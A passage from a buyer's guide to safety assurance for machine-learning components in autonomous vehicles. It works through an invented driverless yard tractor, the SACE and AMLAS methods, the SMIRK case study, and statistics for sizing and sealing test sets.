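Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the distances are:

| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total |
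|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.4 m | 1.9 m | 3.3 m |
| 20 km/h | 2.8 m | 7.7 m | 10.5 m |

At 20 km/h, a tractor whose scanner detected a person 6 metres ahead would still hit that person at about 15 km/h, so the supplier could not credit the scanner with preventing collisions at that speed. At 10 km/h, the tractor would stop 2.7 metres short of the person.

The lower speed also gives the detector more time. If the camera can pick out a person 25 metres away, the detector has 2.6 seconds to recognise them before the tractor must brake from 20 km/h, and 7.8 seconds at 10 km/h. The camera takes more images in the longer time, but they help less if the same glare spoils all of them, as in Pai's taxiing example. The drawback of the lower speed is that trips around the yard take longer.

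The calculation depends on assumptions about the brakes and the ground. For a similar calculation of the gap between two cars, Hawkins and colleagues require the supplier to document and validate the assumed braking performance and road friction. If worn tyres halved the tractor's deceleration, it would need 5.2 metres to stop from 10 km/h, which is still within the scanner's range.

Sub-claim 1.3 is the hardest to support because a scanner that misses one person in 1,000 overall may miss a much larger share of the people the camera misses. Hawkins and colleagues warn that identical components fail on the same inputs, so a backup has to differ from what it backs up. A laser scanner differs from a camera, but heavy rain can impair both, and a worker lying beside a trailer wheel may be hidden from the camera and below the laser beam. If the scanner missed one in 100 of the people the camera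 had missed, the yard could expect nine collisions in 50 years instead of 0.9. The yard should ask for the scanner's results on the people the camera missed.

The same arithmetic is useful when a bought-in part doesn't meet its requirement. According to Hawkins and colleagues, designers can then change the rest of the system and give the part an easier requirement, provided they can still trace every requirement back to the top of the case. If the yard's detector actually missed one person in 500 and the sub-supplier refused to retrain it, the tractor's supplier might fit a better scanner.

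The case also has to cover sensor failure. Hawkins and colleagues describe a passenger shuttle that slows down when its long-range sensors fail and uses its short-range ones to take its passengers somewhere safe. The yard's tractor has no passengers to deliver, and without its scanner it would depend on the detector alone, so the yard should require it to stop if the scanner fails.

### Why the evidence deserves belief

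The reasoning about brakes and sensors is a safety argument, which explains how the system keeps the risk acceptable. A confidence argument gives reasons to believe the safety argument's evidence and assumptions. If a report records that the tractor's detector missed one person in 5,000 trials, that figure supports sub-claim 1.2 in the safety argument. The confidence argument has to show that the trial conditions resembled those in the yard, that the testers recorded every miss, and that they tested the version on sale.

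Bloomfield and colleagues apply this distinction to every use of evidence, with one claim that the report appears to show the result and another that the report is trustworthy. In GSN, a small black square called an assurance claim point marks a place where the supplier must give the reader a confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues put this mark on the list of hazards. Proving all four of the tractor's sub-claims would not establish the top claim if the supplier had overlooked a fifth hazard, such as a trailer coming loose.

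Evidence used to show that other evidence is trustworthy must itself be trustworthy, and Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this "could get horribly recursive". They suggest that a supplier argue only once about matters common to the whole case, such as staff competence and software version control. The buyer still has to trust a person or a laboratory at some point.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence as a research topic, and expect that in many cases people will instead judge whether the remaining doubts are significant. If a supplier says it is 95 per cent confident in its whole case, the buyer should ask how it arrived at that number.

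### Methods for the whole system

A supplier doesn't have to invent the argument from scratch. York's SACE guidance, first issued in July 2022 and revised in July 2026, divides the work into eight stages:

1. Define the operating context.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Specify what safe operation means.
4. Turn that into safety requirements for each level of the design.
5. Justify the design.
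6. Find and manage the failures that the design could introduce.
7. Deal with operation outside the intended domain.
8. Verify the system by testing, mathematical proof or both.

Each stage produces named documents and ends with a reusable argument pattern for the supplier to fill in. For a learned component such as the detector, Hawkins and colleagues refer the supplier to AMLAS. They intend SACE to run alongside development, but the buyer of a finished tractor can still use it as a checklist of documents to request. The buyer can start with the analysis of the machine's decisions and the report that justifies the list of hazards.

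SACE covers only the work before deployment, and it does not address the added risks of several autonomous machines working together. If the yard's tractors coordinate their routes, the supplier needs a further argument to cover those risks.

Adelard's templates cover some of what SACE leaves out. In them, Bloomfield and colleagues replace the claim that a system is safe with the claim that it meets its safety requirements, and add a side claim that those requirements are well defined, complete and valid. They then split the main claim in two: the system meets the requirements at deployment, and it will continue to meet them. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor, and later changes to the system. They also list likely defeaters, drawn from two workshops in 2020 with defence staff and outside experts.

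They had in mind an autonomous transporter, similar to the yard's tractor, that carries equipment over roads and grass but not over marsh or minefields. They call such uses "rather modest" and say the choice reflects how hard it is to justify the safety of learned components. They had not yet applied the templates to a specific vehicle when they published them, and they left the role of human operators largely to future work.

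There is little public evidence of how well these methods work in practice. *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (King and Nair, 2025) describes one defence project that used SACE. The vehicle was an engineering demonstrator designed around shared digital models, and the assurance team wanted to build the safety case on those models too. More than two years after York first issued the guidance, King and Nair had trouble finding examples of SACE being used on real systems, especially in defence, and accepted that they would have to work out part of the implementation themselves. A buyer who requires SACE should therefore allow time for the supplier to learn it, and ask to see an early part of the case so that mistakes can be corrected before they are repeated in the rest.

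### A standard form instead of an argument

A buyer could also give every supplier the same form to fill in. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, recommend this approach. Their study for CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, drew on published work, interviews with 28 people from government, industry and universities, and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They compared three ways to document an AI system:

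| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Short, familiar to developers, easy to compare | Covers only the model; often mixes claims with evidence |
| System card | Covers the safeguards around the model | No agreed structure, so gaps are hard to spot |
| Argument-based case | Presses suppliers to support their claims; shows which evidence supports what | Onerous to write, hard to read, and different for every system |

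Powell and Oswald proposed a system card with six fixed parts: summary information, the mission and legal compliance, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and requirements that need repeated review. Separate guidance would define what counts as good evidence, and contract terms would require suppliers to share that evidence. Powell and Oswald left most of the guidance for others to write, but it matters because suppliers can fill in a form with unsupported claims. One official told them that people can "just write down an opinion" on a model card.

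They call the completed card an assurance case, although they define an assurance case as evidence arranged in a logical argument. Someone can enter the tractor's stopping distance, the scanner's range and the detector's miss rate in separate boxes on a form without having to explain how the three together keep people safe.

The study is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of which method works. Powell and Oswald did not have suppliers complete both a card and an argument for the same system. They cite an earlier report, co-written by Powell, for the view that having to write an argument puts pressure on suppliers to support their claims, and one interview with an academic for the view that arguments are onerous. They recommend trials of the card on real systems. The study also covered national security as a whole, including software for intelligence analysts as well as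 autonomous machines.

Still, their objections to arguments are plausible, and they matter most early in a purchase. A buyer with ten bidders can compare ten forms in a few days, but might need months to review ten arguments with different structures. Small firms may be unable to afford a full case for a contract they will probably lose. A form suits this stage, and it may be enough on its own for a system whose mistakes people can notice and correct in time.

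A full argument is worth requiring once the buyer has one or two preferred bidders and the machine could kill someone. The tractor warrants one because its safety depends on how the detector, scanner, brakes and speed limit work together. Bidders' arguments are easier to compare if the buyer writes the top of the case, including the operating domain, the risk criterion and the main hazards, and asks each bidder to complete the rest. Bidders must be free to add hazards the buyer has missed. The yard could then compare two bidders' answers to sub-claim 1.3 and see which of them had tested the scanner on people the camera missed.

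## The safety argument for a learned component

Sub-claim 1.2 of the tractor's case, that the person detector misses at most one person in 1,000 encounters, needs its own argument. Suppliers can build one with AMLAS, the University of York's method for learned components. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

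| Stage | What goes in | What the supplier does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Decides which requirements the component has to meet | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's requirements | Turns them into figures that a test can measure | Measurable requirements; results of checking them |
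| 3. Data management | Measurable requirements | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; data generation log; data validation results |
| 4. Model learning | Measurable requirements; development and internal test data | Trains several models and chooses one | The model; development log; internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | The model; measurable requirements; verification data | Has a separate team test the model | Verification log and results |
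| 6. Deployment | The model; requirements and descriptions from stage 1; realistic scenarios | Installs the model and tests the whole system | Log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results |

Each stage also has a standard argument diagram in GSN, which the developer completes. AMLAS calls for 34 items in total, including the diagrams, the datasets and the model itself. Developers go through the stages while they build the component, and often return to earlier ones. For example, if verification shows that the detector fails in rain, they may have to collect more images taken in rain.

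The 34 items are lettered A to HH, but a contract should cite them by title because a letter's meaning can change between versions. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revised the last stage, and DD now refers to a log of deployment assumptions instead of the log of erroneous behaviour.

### Scoping

The invented tractor's supplier starts from the safety requirements for the whole machine and decides which of them the detector must meet. The supplier states these in ordinary language, without machine-learning measures. One might be that the detector must report a person in the tractor's path in time for the tractor to stop.

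The argument depends on the requirements for the whole machine being correct, so a faultless case for the detector does not show that the tractor is safe. A bought-in detector adds another risk, because the sub-supplier probably set its requirements before it knew about the yard. It may have been thinking of cars on public roads, where few people crouch beside a wheel. The yard should ask what surroundings the sub-supplier had in mind and compare them, condition by condition, with its own operating domain.

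Some hazards appear only in use. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly detect a cancer but mark too little of the tissue. Its developers had not identified this hazard during design and had to revise their hazard analysis.

### From "do not strike a person" to numbers

The second stage turns the requirement into figures. For the invented yard, the reasoning could go as follows:

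1. The tractors may hit a person at most once in 50 years. With 50 encounters a day and the scanner as a backup, the detector may miss one person in 1,000 encounters.
2. An encounter starts when a person in the tractor's path comes into the camera's view. It counts as a miss if the detector has not confirmed the person by the time they are 6 metres away, where the tractor has to brake.
3. The detector may place a person at most 0.5 metres farther away than they really are. With worn tyres the tractor needs 5.2 metres to stop, so an error of more than 0.8 metres could cause a collision.
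4. The detector confirms a person once it has found one in three consecutive images, so that a stray detection in a single image does not stop the tractor.

The yard can now work out how good the detector has to be on a single image. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second. If a person comes into view 25 metres ahead of a tractor moving at 10 km/h, the camera takes 68 images before the tractor has to brake, so missing the person in a few of them hardly matters. The difficult case is someone who steps out from behind a trailer 8 metres ahead, because the camera takes only seven images before the tractor has to brake.

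Let p be the chance that the detector finds the person in any one image, and q = 1 − p the chance that it doesn't. If the images succeed or fail independently, the chance of missing the person is:

1 − [p³ + 3qp³ + qp³(1 − p³)]

The terms in the brackets are the chances that the first run of three detections ends at the third image, at the fourth, fifth or sixth, and at the seventh. A detector that finds the person in 90 per cent of images would miss about 3 per cent of the people who step out. To miss only one in 1,000, it would have to find the person in about 98.2 per cent of images.

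Misses often cluster, as in Pai's taxiing example, so the yard should also ask for a direct measurement. The supplier can record many seven-image sequences and count how many lack three detections in a row. This count doesn't depend on the images being independent.

The requirements also need a limit on false alarms. At ten images a second, one false detection per 1,000 images would mean 36 an hour. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a component judged by a single measure may pass its tests and still behave in unintended ways. They also require the supplier to specify robustness, meaning that performance must hold up under variations in, for example, lighting or posture.

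Translating requirements into technical measures can weaken them. Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with a car that must recognise stop signs. Its detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of images, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a non-existent sign in less than 1 per cent of images. They replace all three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines the share of real signs that the detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct, across all its sensitivity settings.

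A detector that found 90 per cent of the signs with no false alarms, and never found the rest, would score 0.90 and pass. But it would miss signs in 10 per cent of images, twice what the original requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues tell the developer to justify the threshold by showing it satisfies all three original requirements. A buyer should ask for that justification, and for the miss rate, false-alarm rate and position error as separate figures.

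### What the data must contain

In the third stage, the supplier writes data requirements, collects the data, and checks that it meets them. AMLAS uses three datasets. Developers use the development data for training and validation, and the internal test data to compare finished models. They don't see the verification data until they consider a model ready for release.

AMLAS requires the supplier to consider four properties of the data. For each property, the table gives an invented requirement that the yard could write into its specification.

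| Property | Question | Requirement for the tractor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the data resemble what the component will encounter? | Every image comes from the tractor's model of camera, mounted 1.8 to 2.2 metres above the ground in a paved freight yard | Camera, height and site recorded for each image |
| Completeness | Does it cover the whole operating domain? | At least 60 different people in every combination of posture, light, weather and distance | A table of counts |
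| Accuracy | Are the labels correct? | Each box contains the whole person and is at most 10 per cent too large in either dimension; labellers overlook at most one person in 5,000 | A second team relabels a random sample |
| Balance | Are the proportions suitable? | At least a third of the people in each dataset are not wearing high-visibility clothing | Proportions for each dataset |

**Relevance** often becomes a problem when a supplier reuses old data. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain. The developer argues that the cameras are comparable and removes the signs that Britain doesn't use. This meets the requirement that every sign in the data appear on British roads, but the data still lacks the signs that only Britain uses. If the yard's sub-supplier collected its images at a seaport, the yard should ask what is missing from the data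 as well as what the sub-supplier removed.

**Completeness** is the easiest property for a buyer to check without seeing any images. With four postures (standing, walking, crouching and lying), day and night, dry weather and rain, and three ranges of distance, the yard has 48 combinations. The sub-supplier could report how many different people its data contains in each. For crouching people, an invented report might look like this:

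| Light and weather | 6–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 410 | 520 | 480 |
| Day, rain | 95 | 120 | 88 |
| Night, dry | 74 | 81 | 66 |
| Night, rain | 12 | 7 | 0 |

Only 19 of the 1,953 images show rainy nights. All three combinations in the last row have fewer than the required 60. The table should count people instead of images, because ten seconds of video can supply 100 nearly identical images of one person.

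The number of combinations grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs in seven kinds of weather, at seven times of day and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems will not cover every combination, but the supplier has to show where the gaps are and why they are tolerable.

A developer may fill the gaps with artificial images. Paterson and colleagues do this when their example has too few images of heavy rain. The yard should ask for separate counts of real and artificial images, because artificial images of rain may leave out the drops on the lens.

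**Accuracy** matters in the test data as well as the training data. Suppose the labellers overlooked one person in 500, and the detector missed exactly those people. The test would record no misses, although the detector's true miss rate was twice what the sub-supplier claimed. Labels may also depend on how people settle disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists resolved their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.

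**Balance** concerns the proportions of a dataset, which can include every kind of person and still consist overwhelmingly of one kind. Hawkins and colleagues discuss a model for predicting acute kidney injury in which 93.6 per cent of the data came from male patients, although doctors would use the model for women too. Similarly, a detector trained almost entirely on people in bright jackets might learn to detect the jackets rather than the people.

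A supplier can also make its data look more balanced by changing the categories. The stop-sign example requires equal numbers of every road sign, but the data has too few of some wildlife warnings, so the developer merges them into one category. That is probably harmless, but if the yard's sub-supplier merged "crouching" and "standing" into "person", the report would no longer show the shortage of crouching people.

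None of this shows how many examples are enough. Paterson and colleagues list how to justify data requirements on safety grounds as an open question, and the yard could not derive its figure of 60 from the permitted miss rate. A count is most useful for finding conditions that need more testing.

The buyer should ask for the data requirements, the report that justifies them, the data generation log and the validation results. The log records where the data came from and what the developers changed.

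### Training the model

The developers choose a type of model, train several versions and select one using the internal test data. Their development log should explain these decisions. A buyer should ask how many versions they trained and how they chose among them.

The buyer should also ask whether training started from an existing model. In the stop-sign example, the developers save time by starting with a network from a self-driving truck. The new model may keep patterns that network learned from the truck's data, which is not in the three datasets of stage 3. If a sub-supplier downloaded its starting model, it may know little about the data used to train that model. Even a complete record of the sub-supplier's own images would then not fully account for what the detector learned.

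### Verifying it independently

In the fifth stage, a separate team tests the model on images the developers have never seen. The team looks for realistic situations where the model may fail, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

The verification log should record who ran the tests and how they kept the test data from the developers. The testers and developers may work for the same company, so this data is not necessarily an independent test set held by the buyer. Hawkins and colleagues recommend greater separation for more critical components, possibly with different organisations responsible for development and verification.

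If the team deliberately collects difficult images, the detector's miss rate will be higher in the test than in daily work, so a buyer can easily misread the results. The yard's detector might miss one person in 100 in such a test and still meet its limit of one in 1,000 in ordinary use. To show that it meets the limit, the supplier has to weight the results by how often each condition occurs in the yard, or run another test on ordinary encounters. The yard should therefore ask for results by condition as well as the average. The number of encounters a test needs has to be calculated separately.

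AMLAS also accepts mathematical proof, for example that small changes to an image cannot change the model's output. According to Paterson and colleagues, these methods cannot yet handle many of the large networks that industry uses. Hawkins and colleagues point out that proving the output stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 0.06 does little to show how the model will perform in rain. The fog density at which the detector stops meeting its requirement is a more useful result, because a buyer can compare it with the fog on its own site.

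### Putting it in the machine

The computer in a vehicle is often less powerful than the one that trained the model, so engineers may compress the model by storing its parameters less precisely, which can make it less accurate. Paterson and colleagues therefore have the developer repeat the verification tests on the vehicle's own hardware. A common weakness in the argument is that the test report describes the original model, but the buyer receives the compressed one. The buyer should check that the model version in the report matches the version installed in the vehicle.

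The developer also keeps a log of erroneous behaviour, which records the mistakes the model is likely to make so that the rest of the system can allow for them. If a pedestrian disappears from a few images because something blocks the view, the system can assume that the person is still there. A buyer can use the log to decide what to test first. A missing or very short log probably means that nobody looked hard for failures.

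The system must also check during operation that the developers' assumptions still hold. If they assumed daylight, the machine needs a way to detect darkness and respond safely. The yard should ask for a list of these assumptions and the monitor for each.

### SMIRK, a case that anyone can inspect

Safety cases are usually confidential, but a Swedish group of researchers and companies published a complete one for a pedestrian detector in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022). They followed all six stages of AMLAS and released the software, data and documents. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its detector is a small model from the early 2020s, so its scores are out of date, but the case still shows what a buyer can learn from full records.

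In SMIRK, a radar detects an object and calculates whether the car will hit it within four seconds. If so, a detection model looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second model, the anomaly filter, then rejects anything that looks too different from the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for something like a traffic cone. If the object passes this filter and a few common-sense rules, the car brakes.

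The operating domain is limited to a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The simulator supplied eight human figures, which Borg and colleagues animated in 4,928 scenarios. They used three figures for development, two for internal tests and three (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) for verification. The verification team therefore tested the detector on figures it had never encountered, but the 208,884 verification images included only those three people.

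The results on the verification data for four of the performance requirements were:

| Requirement | Written limit | Detector alone | Detector with anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

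Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the filter meets all four of its requirements, but it fails the requirement for sequences as written. Under that requirement, 99 per cent of sequences must have no more than one miss, which allows 1 per cent to fail, but the limit in the results table is 3 per cent. With the filter, 2.3 per cent fail. Without the filter, the detector meets this requirement but makes too many false detections, so neither version meets all four.

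On the internal test data, the version with the filter met all four written limits, and 0.24 per cent of sequences failed. The problem appeared when the verification team used different data, which is a good reason to keep that data separate.

The filter also increased the number of images in which SMIRK missed a pedestrian within 50 metres, from 165 to 2,927. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. The development data included no construction workers, so the filter may have treated the work clothes as unfamiliar. Once the filter rejects an object, SMIRK continues to ignore it, so a single wrong rejection could prevent the car from braking at all.

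Borg and colleagues' log of erroneous behaviour covers distant children, partly hidden pedestrians and the filter's poor performance at close range, but it omits the problem with the construction worker. Their overall miss rate of 3.2 per cent, well within the limit of 7 per cent, doesn't reveal that problem either. A buyer for a freight yard, where most people wear work clothes, would need the miss rate for each type of person.

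The limits have a weak basis. Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent figure from an illustration in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that SMIRK could achieve it, rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of accidents. A buyer who finds a round or familiar threshold in a supplier's case should ask where it came from.

In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 basic scenarios with a pedestrian, but hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car barely slowed from 58 km/h. Both tests counted as passes because the requirement was only to brake when a collision was imminent. The yard should require the tractor to stop in time.

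Borg and colleagues report other limits. The simulated scenes contain almost nothing beyond what the scripts placed in them, so the detector had little training in telling people from other objects. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature. The companies were so worried about liability that the group removed most records of who had contributed what. The group also warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

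### Where else people have used AMLAS

To Borg and colleagues' knowledge, SMIRK was the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its inventors, although the York team gave them a workshop. Paterson and colleagues report several other applications, including a satellite system that detects wildfires and the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The wildfire system's safety case deals with missed fires and false alarms. The AI Clinician's developers found the first two stages of AMLAS especially hard, because doctors, programmers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment.

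*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the six stages, previously applied to detectors that learn from labelled examples, to systems that learn by trial and reward. Its example is a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or staying too long in unsafe zones. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) draws on AMLAS and similar argument patterns for the object detector in a self-parking car, and calculates how much confidence the safety case deserves.

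*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers models that combine vision, language and driving actions. It also lists assurance work on the component of Baidu's open-source driving system that predicts where other road users will go. Suppliers who prefer the industry standard can consult *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), in which BSI, Britain's standards body, applies the standard to a car's object detector.

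These examples show that people can apply AMLAS to many kinds of system. They are weaker evidence that it makes those systems safer, and Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability". The method still focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. A supplier that offers an AMLAS case for a language model that takes spoken orders should explain what it changed in the method.

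### When the developer keeps its records private

The main weakness of AMLAS for a buyer is that it depends on a cooperative developer who kept full records from the start. Most of the evidence in stages 3 to 5 comes from that developer, and nobody can reliably reconstruct a decision log later.

A buyer may also learn very little from a completed argument without its documents. SMIRK's written argument for each stage is mainly a list of supporting items, which works because anyone can open them. If a confidential case took the same form, the buyer would see only the titles. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* offers a prototype tool that assembles the safety case automatically as developers add their documents, so a tidy diagram may not be a sign of careful reasoning.

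The table shows what the invented yard could reasonably expect if the detector's sub-supplier refused to share its data.

| Item | Available? | What the yard could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and descriptions for the whole tractor | Yes, from the tractor's supplier | Check them against the yard's own operating domain |
| Component description and safety requirements | Yes | Compare them with what the tractor needs; the tractor's supplier can write missing requirements |
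| Data requirements and their justification | Yes, since they contain no data | Look for missing conditions, such as crouching people |
| Development and internal test data | No | – |
| Verification data | No | Build an independent test set instead |
| Data generation log | Perhaps, with sources removed | Learn what kinds of sites and cameras the data came from |
| Data validation results | Perhaps, as counts | Find gaps, but not confirm the counts |
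| Model | Perhaps, as a sealed program | Test it with the yard's own images |
| Model development log | Probably only a summary | Ask about discarded versions and the starting model |
| Internal test and verification results | Yes | Look for weak conditions, but not confirm the scores |
| Verification log | Probably, with details of the data removed | Check who ran the tests and how they kept the data separate |
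| Log of erroneous behaviour | Yes, if the contract requires it | Decide what to test first |
| Scenarios and integration test results | Yes, from the tractor's supplier | Repeat some of the tests in the yard |

The yard should press hardest for the counts in the data validation results, because they show gaps in the data without disclosing any images. If the sub-supplier refuses to share even the counts, the tractor's supplier should mark the claim that the data is sufficient as an unsupported assumption in the safety case, where the yard's managers can see it.

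## How much testing a safety claim needs

The tractor's supplier claims that the person detector misses at most one person in 1,000 encounters. No test can prove such a rate exactly, because chance can make a detector perform better or worse in a test than it would over the long run. A long enough test makes chance an unlikely explanation for a good result, and the buyer can calculate how long the test has to be.

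### A test without a miss

Suppose the detector has the same chance p of missing the person in every encounter, whatever happened in the others. Its chance of getting through n encounters without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The buyer wants a detector that only just breaks the limit to have at most a small chance α of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of encounters:

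n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

With α at 5 per cent, a claim of one miss in 1,000 needs 2,995 encounters without a miss, and a claim of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000. At 50 encounters a day, the yard would need 60 days for the first and about 20 months for the second.

For small p, the number of encounters needed is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Conversely, n trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 3/n.

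Engineers call this 95 per cent confidence. It means that a detector at the limit would fail the test 95 times in 100, which is different from a 95 per cent chance that the claim is true. A supplier should state the level it used. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, mentions that the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent for vehicle components. At that level, 693 clean encounters would be enough to support a limit of one in 1,000.

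A miss during the test makes it longer. These are the numbers of encounters needed at 95 per cent confidence:

| Misses in the test | To claim 1 in 1,000 | To claim 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | about 63,000 |

If the yard's detector missed one person in 2,995 encounters, the result would support only the weaker claim that it misses at most 1.6 people in 1,000 encounters. The buyer and supplier have to choose a row before testing starts. If a supplier plans for no misses, has one, and then carries on to 4,740 encounters, the detector has two chances to pass. A detector whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

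A short test can also fail a good detector. One that misses one person in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would fail the 2,995-encounter test 78 per cent of the time. The supplier can ask for a longer test that allows some misses. With 19,400 encounters and up to 12 misses, the same detector would pass about four times in five, and a detector at the permitted limit would still pass only 5 per cent of the time. That test would take the yard more than a year, so a supplier may prefer to build a detector that misses far fewer people than the claim allows.

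### What counts as one trial

Suppose the supplier reports that the detector missed nobody in 200,000 video frames. By the 3/n rule, this would support a miss rate of at most 0.0015 per cent. However, the frames come from only 400 encounters. Each encounter has about 500 frames because the camera keeps recording while the tractor waits for the person to move on.

Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so each one adds little evidence. The supplier's claim is also about encounters, and the supplier has tested 400 of those. The bound is therefore 3/400, or about 0.75 per cent, which is 500 times the bound calculated from frames and seven and a half times the yard's limit.

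Farooq et al. (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested whether models that take both images and text can warn of danger around a robot. For their main comparisons, they scored whole recordings rather than single frames because neighbouring frames are related. Their analysis of early warnings had only 86 unsafe events for each configuration, far fewer than the number of frames. Even catching all 86 would support only the claim that a model misses at most 3.4 per cent of unsafe events.

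Tests of the network inside a detector face the same difficulty. Pai calculates that testing the network that looks for No Entry signs from a taxiing aircraft needs at least 26,393 independent images to show, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the measured miss rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true one. If the network tends to find or miss the sign in all twelve images from one approach, a tester can safely count only one of them, and the test needs 26,393 approaches. Testing whole approaches directly against the limit of two missed signs in 10,000 would take about 15,000 approaches without a miss for 95 per cent confidence. The direct test also works however the misses within an approach are related.

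Encounters can be related too. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), independence is a reasonable assumption when events are rare and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. Two workers' crossings of the yard, one at noon and one at midnight, probably meet this condition, but fifty passes by one volunteer on a sunny afternoon do not. The yard should therefore ask how many different people, days and places the 400 encounters cover.

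### Repeated attempts at the same test

A detector that misses 0.3 per cent of people, three times the yard's limit, has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without a miss. If a developer tries 20 such detectors, each on a separate set of 1,000 encounters, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent.

The buyer can allow for this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and lengthening the test. If the supplier may submit k versions, and each has at most a 5/k per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that any of them does so is at most 5 per cent. The extra length is modest:

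| Attempts allowed | Clean encounters needed to claim 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 |
| 2 | 3,688 |
| 5 | 4,603 |
| 20 | 5,989 |

The same recorded encounters can be used to test every version, provided the supplier learns only whether each version passed. If the first two versions fail, the supplier would submit the same third version whichever test set they had failed, so the third version cannot be fitted to the peculiarities of this test set.

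More detailed feedback weakens that protection quickly. If the buyer grades each failed version from one to ten, the supplier could prepare ten second versions, one for each grade, and 100 third versions. That makes 111 possible versions across three attempts, and the test would need 7,702 clean encounters instead of 4,093. If the supplier sees the images that its detector missed, the buyer cannot do this calculation.

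The buyer may still want to show the supplier some failures so that it can correct them, but replacing only those encounters in the test is not enough. Suppose a detector misses six people in a recorded test of 2,995 encounters, and the buyer hands over those six encounters and records six new ones. The same detector would pass the other 2,989 again, because a fixed model gives the same result on the same images every time. If the supplier resubmitted it unchanged, it would pass the new test about 99 per cent of the time, even though it misses two people in 1,000 on average.

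The yard could adopt these rules:

1. The buyer or its agent runs the test on its own computers and keeps the images, the labels and the list of misses.
2. The contract fixes the number of attempts before the first one, and every run counts, including any that the supplier stops early.
3. The supplier learns only whether a version passed.
4. If anything more gets out, the buyer retires the whole set.

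The Pentagon expects its testers to add new encounters to the independent test set they must keep. Adding encounters doesn't make the old ones fresh again, so the buyer should score the new ones separately.

Sealed sets take time to collect, so it makes sense to start early. The yard could fit its current tractors with the same model of camera the supplier uses and record encounters while people drive. In six months it would have about 9,000 encounters, enough for three sets of 3,000 that it could open one at a time. Human drivers may approach people at different speeds than the driverless tractor would, so the yard would have to check that the recordings resemble what the driverless tractor's camera would record.

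### Matching the tests to the yard

All these calculations assume that the test encounters are a fair sample of the ones the tractor will have. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote that test cases for ordinary software must likewise be statistically representative of real use, and that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. They knew of no way to measure how demanding a program's surroundings are, so they could not use a result from one site to predict reliability at another.

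A buyer can get closer to a fair sample by dividing the operating domain into conditions, testing in each, and weighting the results by how often each condition occurs. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Suppose 60 per cent of the yard's encounters happen at night, and the supplier offers 6,000 clean test encounters:

| Condition | Share of the yard's encounters | Supplier's 6,000 tests | 3,000 tests in proportion |
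|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 40% | 5,000 | 1,200 |
| Dry night | 50% | 900 | 1,500 |
| Rainy night | 10% | 100 | 300 |

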